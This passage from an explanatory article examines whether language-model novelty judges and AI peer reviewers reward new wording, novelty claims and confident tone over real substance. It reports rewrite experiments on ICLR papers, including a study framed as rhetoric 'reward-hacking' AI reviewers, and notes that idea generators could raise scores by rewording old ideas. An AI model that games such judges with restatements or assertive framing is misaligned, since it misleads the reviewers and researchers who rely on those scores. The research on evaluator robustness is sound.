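# Do language-model judges mistake new wording for new ideas?

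## What a language-model novelty judge does

Researchers now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, as novelty judges, asking them how new a research idea or paper is. Systems that generate research ideas use novelty judges to discard repeats and choose which ideas to pursue. Scientific conferences have also begun to use language models in peer review, where a paper's originality matters a lot.

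An AI-written research proposal built its method around a "resonance graph". *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) documents that an older published paper had the same component under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", which is a table of how strongly each item in a set connects to each of the others. A language-model judge sees the new name but may never see the older paper, so the unfamiliar phrase could push its verdict towards "novel". Jargon, claims that something happens "for the first time", and fashionable terms combined without a worked-out idea might have the same effect.

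### Inputs and verdicts

A novelty judge is usually an off-the-shelf model plus a page of instructions (the prompt). There is no standard version. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) compared many judge designs under controlled conditions in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They note that people who publish a new idea-generating system typically build their own judge along with it and rarely test their design choices.

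Designers first choose what text the judge reads. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges abstracts with the experimental results removed, since a newly generated idea has no results yet. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, used a short plan with a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. Other judges read whole papers. Designers also choose what the judge can compare the idea with. Some supply nothing, so the model has only what it retained from training. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried adding five abstracts of related papers, and Schopf and Färber supply about 25 titles and abstracts per idea.

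The instructions can be very short. An invented example, close in form to a prompt printed in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), might run:

> You are an expert reviewer of machine-learning research. Below are a research idea and four related papers. Judge only how new the idea is compared with those papers, not how clear or practical it is. Give two or three sentences of reasoning, then a score from 1 (all of it already exists) to 5 (nothing like it exists).

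Suppose the idea is to sample several answers to a question, link them in a resonance graph, and estimate the model's uncertainty from the shape of the graph. The judge might score this idea a 4, with the explanation that the resonance graph is a new structure for capturing agreement between answers and that none of the four papers uses it. Or it might score the idea a 1, because the graph is a table of similarities between answers and the second paper already builds one for the same purpose. Both explanations are fluent and fit the requested format, so a reader would have to read the second paper to tell which is right.

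This prompt is an example of pointwise judging because it covers one idea at a time. Many systems use a yes-or-no answer instead of a five-point score, so someone has to decide how novel an idea must be to get a yes. Sternlicht and colleagues set the threshold at the level of a top AI conference, so an idea could contain something original and still fail. Pairwise judging needs no threshold because the model gets two ideas and picks the more novel one. But this loses some information, since the more novel of two ideas may still not be new.

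Pairwise judges are known to favor an idea because it comes first (or second), so Sternlicht and colleagues ran each comparison three times in each order and counted the six votes, recording an even split as a tie. Designers can combine many such comparisons into a tournament to rank a whole pool of ideas.

Either format can include a literature check, a step that searches for similar papers and compares the idea with them. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate one for full papers. The system extracts each claimed contribution, retrieves candidate papers, and compares the claim with the full text of each candidate. It then judges whether the older paper can refute the claim, cannot refute it, or has an unclear relation to it. A refutation must include matching quotations from both papers, and the software downgrades it to "cannot refute" if it cannot find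 them in the texts. This protects authors from invented accusations but misses some real overlaps. Zhang and colleagues state that "cannot refute" means only that this search found nothing, which does not establish novelty.

### Where people use them

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) surveyed 17 automated research pipelines and found that almost all of those that generate ideas also check them for novelty. In several, ideas that fail the check are discarded. The AI Scientist, a system designed to go from idea to finished manuscript (Lu, Lu et al., 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*), searches the literature repeatedly and drops ideas that are too close to existing papers. CoI-Agent rejects such ideas and generates replacements. Other pipelines treat the judge's score only as advice, or rank their ideas against one another.

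The consequences of a mistake depend on how the judge is used. If a filter treats new terms as a new idea, it lets through restatements, which are texts that present an earlier method in different terms without acknowledging the earlier work. A ranking can place a restatement above an honestly presented idea with a plainer name, and the ranking helps decide which ideas receive computing time and human attention. Developers also use novelty judges to show that their system produces newer ideas than a rival's. If the judge inside the system and the judge in the evaluation favor the same wording, the evaluation will not reveal that bias.

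Novelty judges are also used in program search. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) includes a judge that compares two pieces of code and answers NOVEL or NOT_NOVEL, with instructions to look for different algorithms and structures and to ignore trivial differences. Renaming a variable would be a trivial difference, since it changes the wording of the code but not the idea.

The largest trial of AI peer review so far took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which worked in stages. The stage that assessed significance had a web search tool for finding related work. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.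 Survey respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, but the most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

Other machine-learning conferences regulate reviewers' own use of language models. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits AI help if reviewers disclose it and include their own original assessment. ICML has two policies and lets authors require the stricter one for their papers, which bars reviewers from using language models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) objects that nobody can enforce such a rule. NeurIPS (2026) set up an experiment that randomly determines whether a reviewer may consult a model. Some research groups run dedicated novelty tools on real submissions. Zhang and colleagues published reports on more than 500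 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) tested a three-stage system on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025.

A less familiar use is in open-ended learning, which tries to build agents that keep acquiring new skills without a fixed goal. Such an agent can always find learnable tasks that would teach it little, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a list of the tasks that the agent already did well and asked which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. The training program then multiplied the sampling weight of every "boring" task by 0.001, so the agent almost never practised it. One test, in a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks.

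Earlier researchers wrote formulas for novelty, and agents learned to satisfy them with solutions that differed on the surface but were trivial underneath. OMNI used a language model instead, in the hope that training on human writing had given it the human sense of what is interesting, which no formula had captured. If the model also rewards surface differences, such as new wording, the same problem returns in a form that is harder to inspect.

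Later systems kept the approach and added a comparison with past tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has the model compare each generated task with the most similar ones in an archive. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) does the same with the three nearest neighbours, and the model gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the task is "interestingly new". *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that designers in this line of work take the notion of interest from a model without comparing it with what people select.

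### Novelty depends on what already exists

An idea is novel relative to prior work, the research available when somebody produced it. Liu and colleagues tested novelty checks by rewriting published papers as new-looking proposals and giving each check a pool of earlier papers for comparison. A check should reject a proposal as a copy when the pool includes the original paper, and pass the unchanged proposal as new relative to the pool when the original is removed.

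A new method or finding counts as novel, but judges are given different rules for new combinations of known elements. Schopf and Färber allow that these can be novel, and rate new ways of combining known approaches 3 on a five-point scale, or "somewhat novel". The checker in *Human-LLM Compound System for Scientific Ideation through Facet Recombination and Novelty Evaluation* (2024) accepts an idea if no retrieved paper combines existing concepts in the same way. Sternlicht and colleagues more strictly told their judges not to credit pipelines that string common methods together unless the combination is highly non-trivial. Under the looser rules, a string of buzzwords has a good chance of passing, since few papers will contain that exact combination. Judges may therefore praise empty recombinations partly because of their instructions.

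Novelty is also separate from quality. A careful, useful paper can repeat a known method, and a new idea can be bad. Surprise depends on what people expected. A failed replication may surprise a field even though the experiment is twenty years old. Impact depends on what others do with the work. Sternlicht and colleagues list surprise and impact as separate criteria, but the scales in use often combine them with novelty. The top grade in Schopf and Färber's scale mentions the potential to open new research directions, and the human ratings behind their benchmark were for "novelty and significance" together. *OMNI-EPIC* lists novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile as examples of a single quality, interestingness. When a more confident rewrite raises a combined score like these, it is hard to tell which of the qualities the judge rated higher.

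### Substance, framing and invariance

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) represent an idea as a pair, I = ⟨S, T⟩. S is the substance, which consists of the research problem, the mechanism of the method, the relations between its variables, and the verifiable contributions. T is the presentation, including length, rhetorical force, structure, confidence and any claims of newness. For example, "resonance graph" and "weighted adjacency matrix" are different presentations of the same substance.

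True novelty depends on S and on prior work. T has no place in it. The judge, however, receives S and T tangled together in one text, along with some background information K, such as a list of related abstracts. Call its score J(I, K). Now rewrite the idea so that only the presentation changes, from T to T′. The shift in the score is

Δ = J(⟨S, T′⟩, K) − J(⟨S, T⟩, K).

If the plain version scores 3 and a version with "for the first time" in the opening line scores 4, then Δ is +1. A judge is invariant to framing if changing T alone does not change the score. Since a single score can vary by chance, researchers look for a systematic shift over many ideas.

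Invariance is a demand on the novelty score only. If a rewrite turns a muddled paragraph into a readable one, a separate score for clarity ought to rise. The novelty score ought to stay put. (If the muddle hides the method altogether, the sensible verdict is that the judge cannot tell, which is different from a verdict that the idea is old.)

The word "framing" has a second meaning in this field. The scale in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) gives 3 points for originality when a candidate's "framing" is absent from the background text. Here it means the angle or object of inquiry, which is part of a research question's substance, and a mere paraphrase scores 0. Still, a model that interprets the instruction loosely could reward new vocabulary.

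A judge that gives every idea a 3 never changes its score in response to wording, but it is useless, so Ji and colleagues also require the score to change when the substance does. Changing the wording without changing the substance is easy to define but hard to do. Someone who expands a vague plan may supply a mechanism that was missing, and a higher score would then be fair.

A judge can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with a preference for new wording. K may lack the crucial older paper, and then even a perfect comparison will miss it. Odd vocabulary can cause this too, by keeping the search from finding that paper. Zhang and colleagues warn that authors could use vague terms to keep related work from turning up. The verdict may also be unstable. Sternlicht and colleagues found that removing the mention of human reviewers from a pairwise prompt changed one model's verdict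 on 55.8% of pairs, though the ideas had not changed.

For the resonance graph, one can test whether the search caused the error by giving the judge the older paper. If the judge now labels the proposal a copy, the search was at fault. If it still rates the proposal as new, one can rename the graph and run the judge again several times to see whether the verdict changes with the name or varies regardless of it.

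## Why a judge might take wording for novelty

When neither a literature check nor memory supplies the relevant earlier papers, a judge can assess novelty only from the paper's text, including the names given to its methods and any claim to be first. These features can indicate real novelty, so learning them can improve a model's judgments, but authors can easily add them to a paper without new ideas.

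### Novelty claims as evidence

Take an invented example. A judge reads 1,000 proposals, of which 200 (20%) are new. Novelty claims such as "for the first time" appear in 60% of the new proposals and 30% of the old ones, perhaps because many researchers check before they write such a thing. So 120 new proposals and 240 old ones make the claim, and the chance that a proposal with a claim is new is

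P(new | claim) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%.

A judge that knows nothing else about a proposal is right to raise its estimate that the proposal is new from 20% to 33% when it sees a claim. It is also right to lower the estimate to 12.5% when it sees none, since only 80 of the 640 proposals without a claim are new.

Now suppose every author adds the claim, or a generator writes it into every proposal. All 1,000 proposals contain it and 200 are still new, so the share of proposals with the claim that are new falls back to 20%. A judge that learned the old pattern still gives each proposal a 33% chance of being new. A filter that passes anything the judge rates above 30% then lets through all 800 old ideas.

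If every proposal makes the claim, they all get the same estimate, so the claim doesn't affect their ranking. It distorts the ranking more when only some authors add it. Adding the claim to an old idea raises the judge's estimate that it is new from 12.5% to 33%, which puts it above a new idea without the claim. If every old idea included the claim and the new ideas stayed as they were, only 120 of the 920 proposals with the claim would be new (13%). The claim would then be evidence against novelty, but the judge would still treat it as evidence for novelty.

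The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar vocabulary, since new ideas often need new names. But the argument assumes that the model learned to associate such wording with novelty and that it fails to adjust when authors' habits change, and neither is certain. Reviewers often complain about overclaiming, and a model trained on such reviews could have learned to distrust the phrase "for the first time".

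### Old methods under new names

New terms can also mislead a judge by making it less likely to recall earlier work, because what a model recalls depends on the wording of its prompt. "Weighted adjacency matrix" is a standard phrase, so it may prompt the model to recall older methods that use one. If a paper calls the matrix a "resonance graph" instead, the model is much less likely to recall those methods, even if they were in its training data.

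A keyword search has a similar problem. It ranks papers by the words they share with the query, and a query taken from the proposal will contain "resonance graph", a term the older paper doesn't use. The search may instead return chemistry papers, where the term has an unrelated meaning. Semantic search, which compares numerical representations of what texts mean, should work better, though it still starts from the proposal's own description of its idea.

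Even a judge with no preference for new words can mistake a renamed idea for a new one if it trusts its search too much. In the example of 200 new and 800 old ideas, suppose (again inventing the numbers) that a search finds the older paper for 90% of old ideas that use standard terms. It finds nothing for the 200 new ideas and 80 of the old ones, so an idea with an empty search is 71% likely to be new. If authors rename their methods and the search succeeds for only 40% of old ideas, it finds nothing for 480 of them, and the likelihood drops to 29%. A judge that does not allow for the renaming will still estimate 71%.

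Exact wording is a poor guide to originality even among real papers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of word sequences absent from a large collection of web text, in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. They compared the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR 2024, grouping papers by their soundness and presentation scores so that the remaining difference would mostly reflect creativity. Accepted and rejected papers both averaged 0.71 on the index. Acceptance is only a rough stand-in for novelty, but the result fits their conclusion that unique word sequences indicate uncommon phrasing rather than original ideas.

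### Picking the top few

Systems that generate ideas often produce many and keep only the few that score highest, which makes scoring errors matter more. An idea's score can be written as s = n + e, where n is its real novelty and e is everything else that affected the score, including wording and chance. Even if e averages zero over the whole pool, it will average above zero among the ideas kept, because a large e helps an idea get selected, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

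Suppose real novelty varies between ideas with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the error varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, both following a bell curve. Scores then have a standard deviation of 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Error accounts for 36% of the variance and so, on average, for 36% of a high scorer's lead over the mean. The best-scoring of 10 ideas will be about 1.5 points above the mean, with 0.55 of that due to error. With 1,000 ideas, those figures rise to about 3.2 and 1.2.

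The winner from the larger pool is still actually more novel, at 2.1 points above the mean compared with 1.0 for the smaller pool's winner. But its score also overstates its novelty by about twice as much as the other winner's score does. If the ideas in a pool are all about equally derivative, nearly all of the winner's lead is error.

Averaging several runs of the judge removes much of the chance error but not the effect of wording, which pushes the score the same way every time. The problem could get worse if a generator revises its proposals to raise their scores, since changing the wording is usually easier than finding a better idea.

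### The case for the opposite bias

Strange wording could also plausibly lower a score. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so a model used as a judge might favor text that is easy for it to predict. A proposal that used the term "resonance graph" would then score lower than one that used the standard name.

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

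PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more familiar text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain why model judges favor their own answers. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies to the same question and vote for the better one. As a judge, GPT-4 had a strong bias towards its own replies. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's.

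The team then tested how six open models' choices varied with the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Four of the six favored the more predictable reply more strongly than the human voters did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply itself. A model's own writing is also more predictable to it on average, so a preference for predictable text could produce self-preference without any self-recognition. Newer models from the Llama family showed the same preference.

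This is decent evidence about chat replies, but it applies less directly to judgments of novelty. A judge that rewards familiar text when choosing the better reply may look for surprising text when choosing the newer idea. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference. They also compared existing replies without rewriting any to change perplexity alone, so the preference could come from something that tends to accompany predictable text, such as style. For example, GPT-4 preferred its own list of blue items, which opened with a remark that it could not see the user's surroundings, over a plain list that people liked better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore examines response style and the data used in the later stages of training as ways to reduce self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability each judge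 assigns to each reply, to check whether this explains why judges favor models from their own family.

Perplexity should not serve as a novelty score. A typing error raises it without adding an idea, and a new idea in ordinary sentences may barely change it, because most of the tokens in any paper are grammar, definitions and set phrases. Lu and colleagues, who describe perplexity as a measure of fluency, found an average of 8.62 for accepted papers and 8.50 for rejected ones in the ICLR sample, a trivial gap given a standard deviation of about 1.6 within each group. In their other two tests, perplexity was slightly higher for the group expected to be less novel. Stories by language models scored higher than stories by people, and conventional solutions to practical problems scored higher than unconventional ones.

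The familiarity hypothesis allows a judge to reward some kinds of hype, because "We propose a novel framework" and many strings of fashionable terms are very predictable. The same judge could give a lower score to a paper that uses a newly coined name. Both hypotheses therefore allow stock hype to raise scores, and their predictions differ mainly for wording that is actually unusual.

### Audiences that liked nonsense

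People can also give good marks to impressive presentations that have no substance. In 1970 an actor posing as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior, lectured to a group of university teachers on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) had reworked a popular article on game theory by adding ambiguities, invented concepts, false inferences and contradictions. They later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups, and all three groups evaluated it positively (Strømsø, 2016, *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of research on the "Dr. Fox effect"). According to Armstrong (1980), none of the 55 people realized that the lecture was nonsense.

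The questionnaire was weak, though, because it did not ask whether people had understood Fox. One commenter in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum thread about the experiment, points out that the questionnaire asked whether he seemed interested in his subject and presented his material in an interesting way, both of which were true. Some written comments, such as "Too intellectual a presentation", look like polite admissions that people had not understood him.

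Ware and Williams ran a better-controlled version in 1975. The same actor recorded six lectures on one medical topic, with three levels of content and either a lively or a flat delivery. According to the abstract, as quoted in the magazine Discover, 207 students rated the lectures and took a 26-question test. The ratings reflected how much content a lecture covered only when the delivery was flat. But students also learned more from the lively lectures, so a lively delivery was partly a good cue to a lecture's quality.

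A later reanalysis, also covered by Strømsø, split the overall rating into separate qualities. Liveliness affected the marks for enthusiasm, while content affected the marks for the lecturer's knowledge. This pattern varied with whether students expected a reward for doing well on the test. A single combined score may likewise make a novelty judge seem worse at assessing substance than it is.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (Peer and Babad, 2014) repeated the original experiment with the old film and questionnaire, and added a question about learning. Students again rated Fox well, but most said they had learned nothing. About 30% thought they had learned something, by Strømsø's reading of the results. Participants who already knew game theory found the content meaningless but still described Fox as engaging. Knowing the field let them separate the performance from the content,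 and giving a novelty judge the prior work should do roughly the same.

Dr. Fox's audience heard his voice and jokes and saw his gestures. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, used only written sentences, which are closer to what a language model receives. They took statements from websites that randomly arrange vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked people to rate how profound each one was from 1 to 5. In the first of four studies, 279 students gave ten such statements an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3.

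In the third study, 114 participants gave an average rating of 2.72 to a set that mixed random statements with vague posts by the author Deepak Chopra, 3.05 to well-known motivational quotations, and 1.44 to mundane sentences such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". In the fourth study, with 232 people, the random statements averaged 2.29 and the quotations 3.13. So people distinguished nonsense from conventional wisdom, but they rated the nonsense well above plain true sentences.

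Pennycook and colleagues propose that some people readily find almost anything profound, and that some fail to notice when they should be suspicious of a statement. There is evidence for both. A few participants found even the mundane sentences profound, and people who did better on reasoning tests tended to rate the random statements as less profound. Participants may also have assumed that a sentence in a psychology study must mean something.

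These experiments establish that an evaluator can respond to presentation when the content is missing. They say little about whether language models do so. Profundity and good teaching are not novelty, and a person who is bored, charmed or embarrassed to admit confusion has no obvious counterpart in a model that reads a prompt. Models do learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they could have picked up the habit, but that has to be tested on models. (Researchers have since asked language models to rate empty statements.)

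### Telling the explanations apart

Content-preserving rewrites can separate the two accounts if researchers vary strangeness and novelty claims independently.

| Change | If wording is a cue to novelty | If the judge prefers familiar text |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a standard term with a coined one | Score rises | Score falls |
| Add a novelty claim in stock phrasing | Score rises | Score moves no more than for any other stock sentence |
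| Add a novelty claim in odd phrasing | Score rises | Score falls |
| Give the same rewrite to a different model | Score probably moves the same way | Direction depends on that model's own perplexity |

The same judge might reward a coined name as a sign of novelty and penalize it for being hard to predict. These effects could cancel out, leaving the average score almost unchanged. Researchers would need to measure perplexity alongside the score to separate them.

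Researchers can separate cues from failed recall by using papers published after the judge's training ended. Renaming the methods in these papers cannot interfere with recall, because the judge was not trained on them. If the coined name still raises the score when the judge is given no literature, it is working as a cue. With older papers, the rise could come from either the cue or failed recall unless researchers also supply the original.

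Researchers can also tell the judge that the generator automatically adds a novelty claim to every proposal in the batch. A judge that weighs evidence sensibly should then ignore the claim, and in the invented example its estimate would return from 33% to 20%. If the estimate stays at 33%, the judge is still responding to the claim even though it carries no information.

The selection effect predicts that experts who do not know the judge's scores will disagree with it most about its top-ranked ideas, and that the gap between their scores and the judge's will widen as the pool of ideas grows. If the top scores fall when the judge scores the same ideas again, chance produced part of the gap, but if they fall only after someone rewrites the ideas in plain terms, wording produced part of it.

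## Experiments that reword whole papers

An AI reviewer that reads a full paper has the methods, results and references to go on, as well as the authors' claims of novelty. Two teams have reworded complete papers to test whether presentation still affects the scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, started with 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They took 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, so the sample ran from very weak papers to some of the best, and removed anything that identified the authors.

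Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote every paper along six dimensions, changing one at a time in two opposite directions. On "novelty stance", for example, one version stated the paper's claims and their newness more assertively and the other more cautiously. Each model wrote 12 versions of each paper, for a total of 2,880 rewritten papers.

The reviewers were Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They had no web search, so they could judge novelty only from the paper and what they had learned in training. Each reviewer gave every version an overall rating out of 10, once under standard instructions and once under strict ones. Under the strict instructions, reviewers were told to give high ratings only with concrete evidence and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

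### Two opposite rewrites

Comparing a paper before and after one rewrite cannot show that its stance changed the score. A model that makes a paper more assertive also smooths its sentences, reorganizes its paragraphs and perhaps introduces mistakes. Suppose these side effects change the score by r, while assertive wording raises it by a and cautious wording lowers it by c. Then

assertive version − original = r + a

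cautious version − original = r − c

and the gap between the two versions is a + c, which no longer contains r. This assumes that the side effects are about the same in both directions. That is plausible, because the same model made both versions from the same original under the same general rules.

The table shows the average change in overall rating, pooled over both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both sets of instructions. The last column shows the number of papers whose "upward" version had the higher average rating.

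| Dimension | "Upward" version | Change | "Downward" version | Change | Gap | Papers (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty stance | Assertive about claims and newness | +0.187 | Cautious | −0.353 | 0.54 | 117 |
| Evidence framing | Stresses reported comparisons | +0.289 | Plays them down | −0.303 | 0.59 | 116 |
| Scope | Broad, within what the results support | +0.136 | Tied to the settings tested | −0.289 | 0.43 | 113 |
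| Contributions | Listed and signposted | +0.192 | Worked into the narrative | +0.049 | 0.14 | 79 |
| Technical register | Formal and explicit | +0.142 | Plain | +0.034 | 0.11 | 73 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | +0.017 | Simple | +0.006 | 0.01 | 62 |

The row on contributions shows why the second direction matters. Signposting the contributions raised ratings by 0.192, slightly more than assertive claims of novelty did, so an experiment with only upward rewrites would have ranked signposting higher. But ratings also rose a little when the models instead worked the contributions into the narrative, so some of the gain probably came from the rewriting itself. The gap between the two directions is almost four times as large for novelty stance as for contributions.

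These changes are small on a ten-point scale, but they can move a paper across an acceptance threshold. Li and colleagues counted a rating of 6 or more as a weak acceptance. Assertive novelty claims raised the share of weak acceptances by 4.8 percentage points and cautious ones lowered it by 7.2, a difference of 12 points. The difference was 13 points for evidence framing.

### Claims of newness and ornate language

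Sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences had almost no effect on the overall rating. Under either set of instructions, the 95% intervals for the simpler version exclude an average change of more than a tenth of a point. The sophisticated version scored higher for 62 papers and the simple version for 51, a nearly even split. On presentation, the sophisticated version scored slightly lower than the original.

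This counts against the simplest form of the jargon hypothesis, that impressive language alone makes work look original. If impressive language were the main problem, the bottom row of the table should show a large gap. The results for technical register support the hypothesis slightly more, since formal exposition raised ratings by 0.142 and plain exposition hardly changed them. But formal exposition can also make a method more explicit, so some of that gain may be deserved.

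The result is weaker evidence about invented terminology, because Li and colleagues made papers' language more elaborate but did not set out to rename known methods, for example by calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The average could also be small because opposite reactions to unusual wording cancelled out.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) independently found a similar result about vocabulary, using 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper to resemble the English of either a native or a non-native writer. The native version had a wider vocabulary, more stock academic phrases and more varied syntax, but both versions were grammatical and the prompts forbade any change to technical terms. Six AI reviewers then scored the papers. Depending on the reviewer, the native version received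 the higher score 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and none of the six differences was statistically significant.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked whether the two versions were too alike for the reviewers to distinguish by instructing them to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and four of the six reviewers showed a significant preference for it. So most of the reviewers could detect the difference, but it did not affect their ratings under normal instructions. Under those instructions, four of the six did give the native version better marks for clarity, while their marks for soundness, significance and evidence stayed largely the same, as expected of a reviewer that separates wording from substance.

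### Novelty or general confidence

When the rewriting models changed a paper's "novelty stance", they changed how assertively it stated its supported claims in general, as well as how it described their newness with phrases such as "for the first time". The effect could therefore come from confident writing of any kind.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the effect of confident wording separately. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version of each paper, with more words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", and a hedged version, with more words such as "may" and "suggests". The prompt for the confident version prohibited promotional or unsupported claims. All six reviewers favored the confident version more often than the hedged one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged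 one higher for 6%, and the rest tied. It would have accepted 21% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

Confident wording can therefore produce an effect like that of novelty stance, even without added claims of newness. The two experiments used different reviewers and rewrites, so they cannot show how much of the novelty effect would remain without confident wording.

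The sub-scores also suggest that wording affects scores generally, not just judgments of novelty. Besides the overall rating, Li and colleagues collected scores for contribution, soundness and presentation, which mostly averaged about 3. Under standard instructions, assertive novelty wording raised contribution, the score closest to novelty, by 0.077, and cautious wording lowered it by 0.143. But soundness, which should not depend on whether an idea is new, moved in the same directions, by +0.059 and −0.101. Evidence framing, which concerns results, produced almost the same gap in contribution (0.218) as novelty stance did (0.220). If the reviewers had treated claims of newness specifically as evidence of novelty, novelty stance should have had a clearly larger effect on contribution than evidence framing did.

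In the other experiment, reviewers scored "significance" in response to the question of whether the work makes a "meaningful, novel contribution to the field". Confident wording improved this score for all six reviewers, but it also improved their soundness and evidence scores. The most likely explanation is that assertive writing makes a paper look better in most respects, including novelty.

Neither experiment included a separate novelty score, so neither can settle this. The sub-scores are also not always a good guide to why an overall rating changed. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, changes in the overall rating and changes in the contribution score had rank correlations of about 0.7, but for Sonnet 5 under standard instructions the correlation was close to zero.

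### Caution costs more than assertion gains

For novelty stance and scope, most of the gap came from the drop in scores for the cautious version. Cautious novelty wording lowered scores by 0.353 points, almost twice as much as assertive wording raised them.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same asymmetry when their reviewers also scored the original papers. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about 0.1 points or less. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions significantly below the originals, Gemini by about half a point.

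This may be partly because the originals were already confident. They contained 1.5 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged ones. The hedged versions therefore differed from the originals much more than the confident ones did, so a larger change in the score would be expected.

A judge that treats assertive claims as evidence of novelty could also produce this pattern if nearly everyone makes such claims, because omitting the claim would then count against a paper more than including it would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of papers are new, and that 90% of the new papers and 75% of the others confidently claim novelty. A paper that makes the claim then has a 23% chance of being new, only slightly above the original 20%, while a paper that doesn't has a 9% chance.

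Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and emphatic words separately, with three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores. Adding emphatic words evidently does not reliably raise a paper's score. Removing the added emphatic words made a significant difference only to Sonnet 4.6, which scored the papers lower without them. Adding emphatic words to the hedged versions lowered all three reviewers' scores, perhaps because a text full of both "may" and "clearly" reads as inconsistent.

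A penalty for hedging may not always be a mistake. "Our method may improve accuracy" is weaker than "our method improves accuracy", and a reviewer could reasonably take the author's doubt as information about the evidence. But the methods and reported numbers were supposed to be the same in both versions, and a reviewer that can see them should not need to rely much on the author's tone.

### Differences between reviewers

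The five reviewers that Li and colleagues tested mostly rated the assertive versions above the cautious ones, but they disagreed on whether the assertive versions were better than the originals. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 mini raised its rating by 0.47 points for Opus 4.8's assertive novelty versions and lowered it by 0.62 for the cautious ones. Sonnet 5 usually rated even the assertive versions slightly below the originals, and it lowered its ratings of the cautious ones by about half a point.

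Under standard instructions, GPT-5.5's average rating rose by only 0.06 for the assertive novelty versions that GPT-5.5 itself had written and did not change for the cautious ones. Yet the share of papers it rated 6 or higher rose from 50% for the originals to 61% for the assertive versions. The average changed little because some papers that started with high ratings lost points while others moved up past the threshold. A judge's decisions can therefore change even when its average rating hardly does.

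Rewrites by Opus 4.8 generally produced larger gaps between the two directions than rewrites by GPT-5.5. As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 showed no sign of favoring its own prose. Under standard instructions, its ratings for the six upward rewrites rose by an average of 0.09 when it had written them and by 0.17 when Opus 4.8 had.

Li and colleagues also had each model apply all six upward changes at once. The average rating rose by 0.20 points, far less than the six separate gains combined, which total 0.96. Nearly all of the increase came from Opus 4.8's versions, which gained 0.38 points, while GPT-5.5's gained 0.03.

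Strict instructions lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93 but did not make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. The gap between assertive and cautious novelty wording was 0.47 points under standard instructions and 0.61 under strict ones, although the reviewers had been told not to reward presentation for its own sake. For the six dimensions taken together, strict instructions had no consistent effect on sensitivity.

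### The starting score

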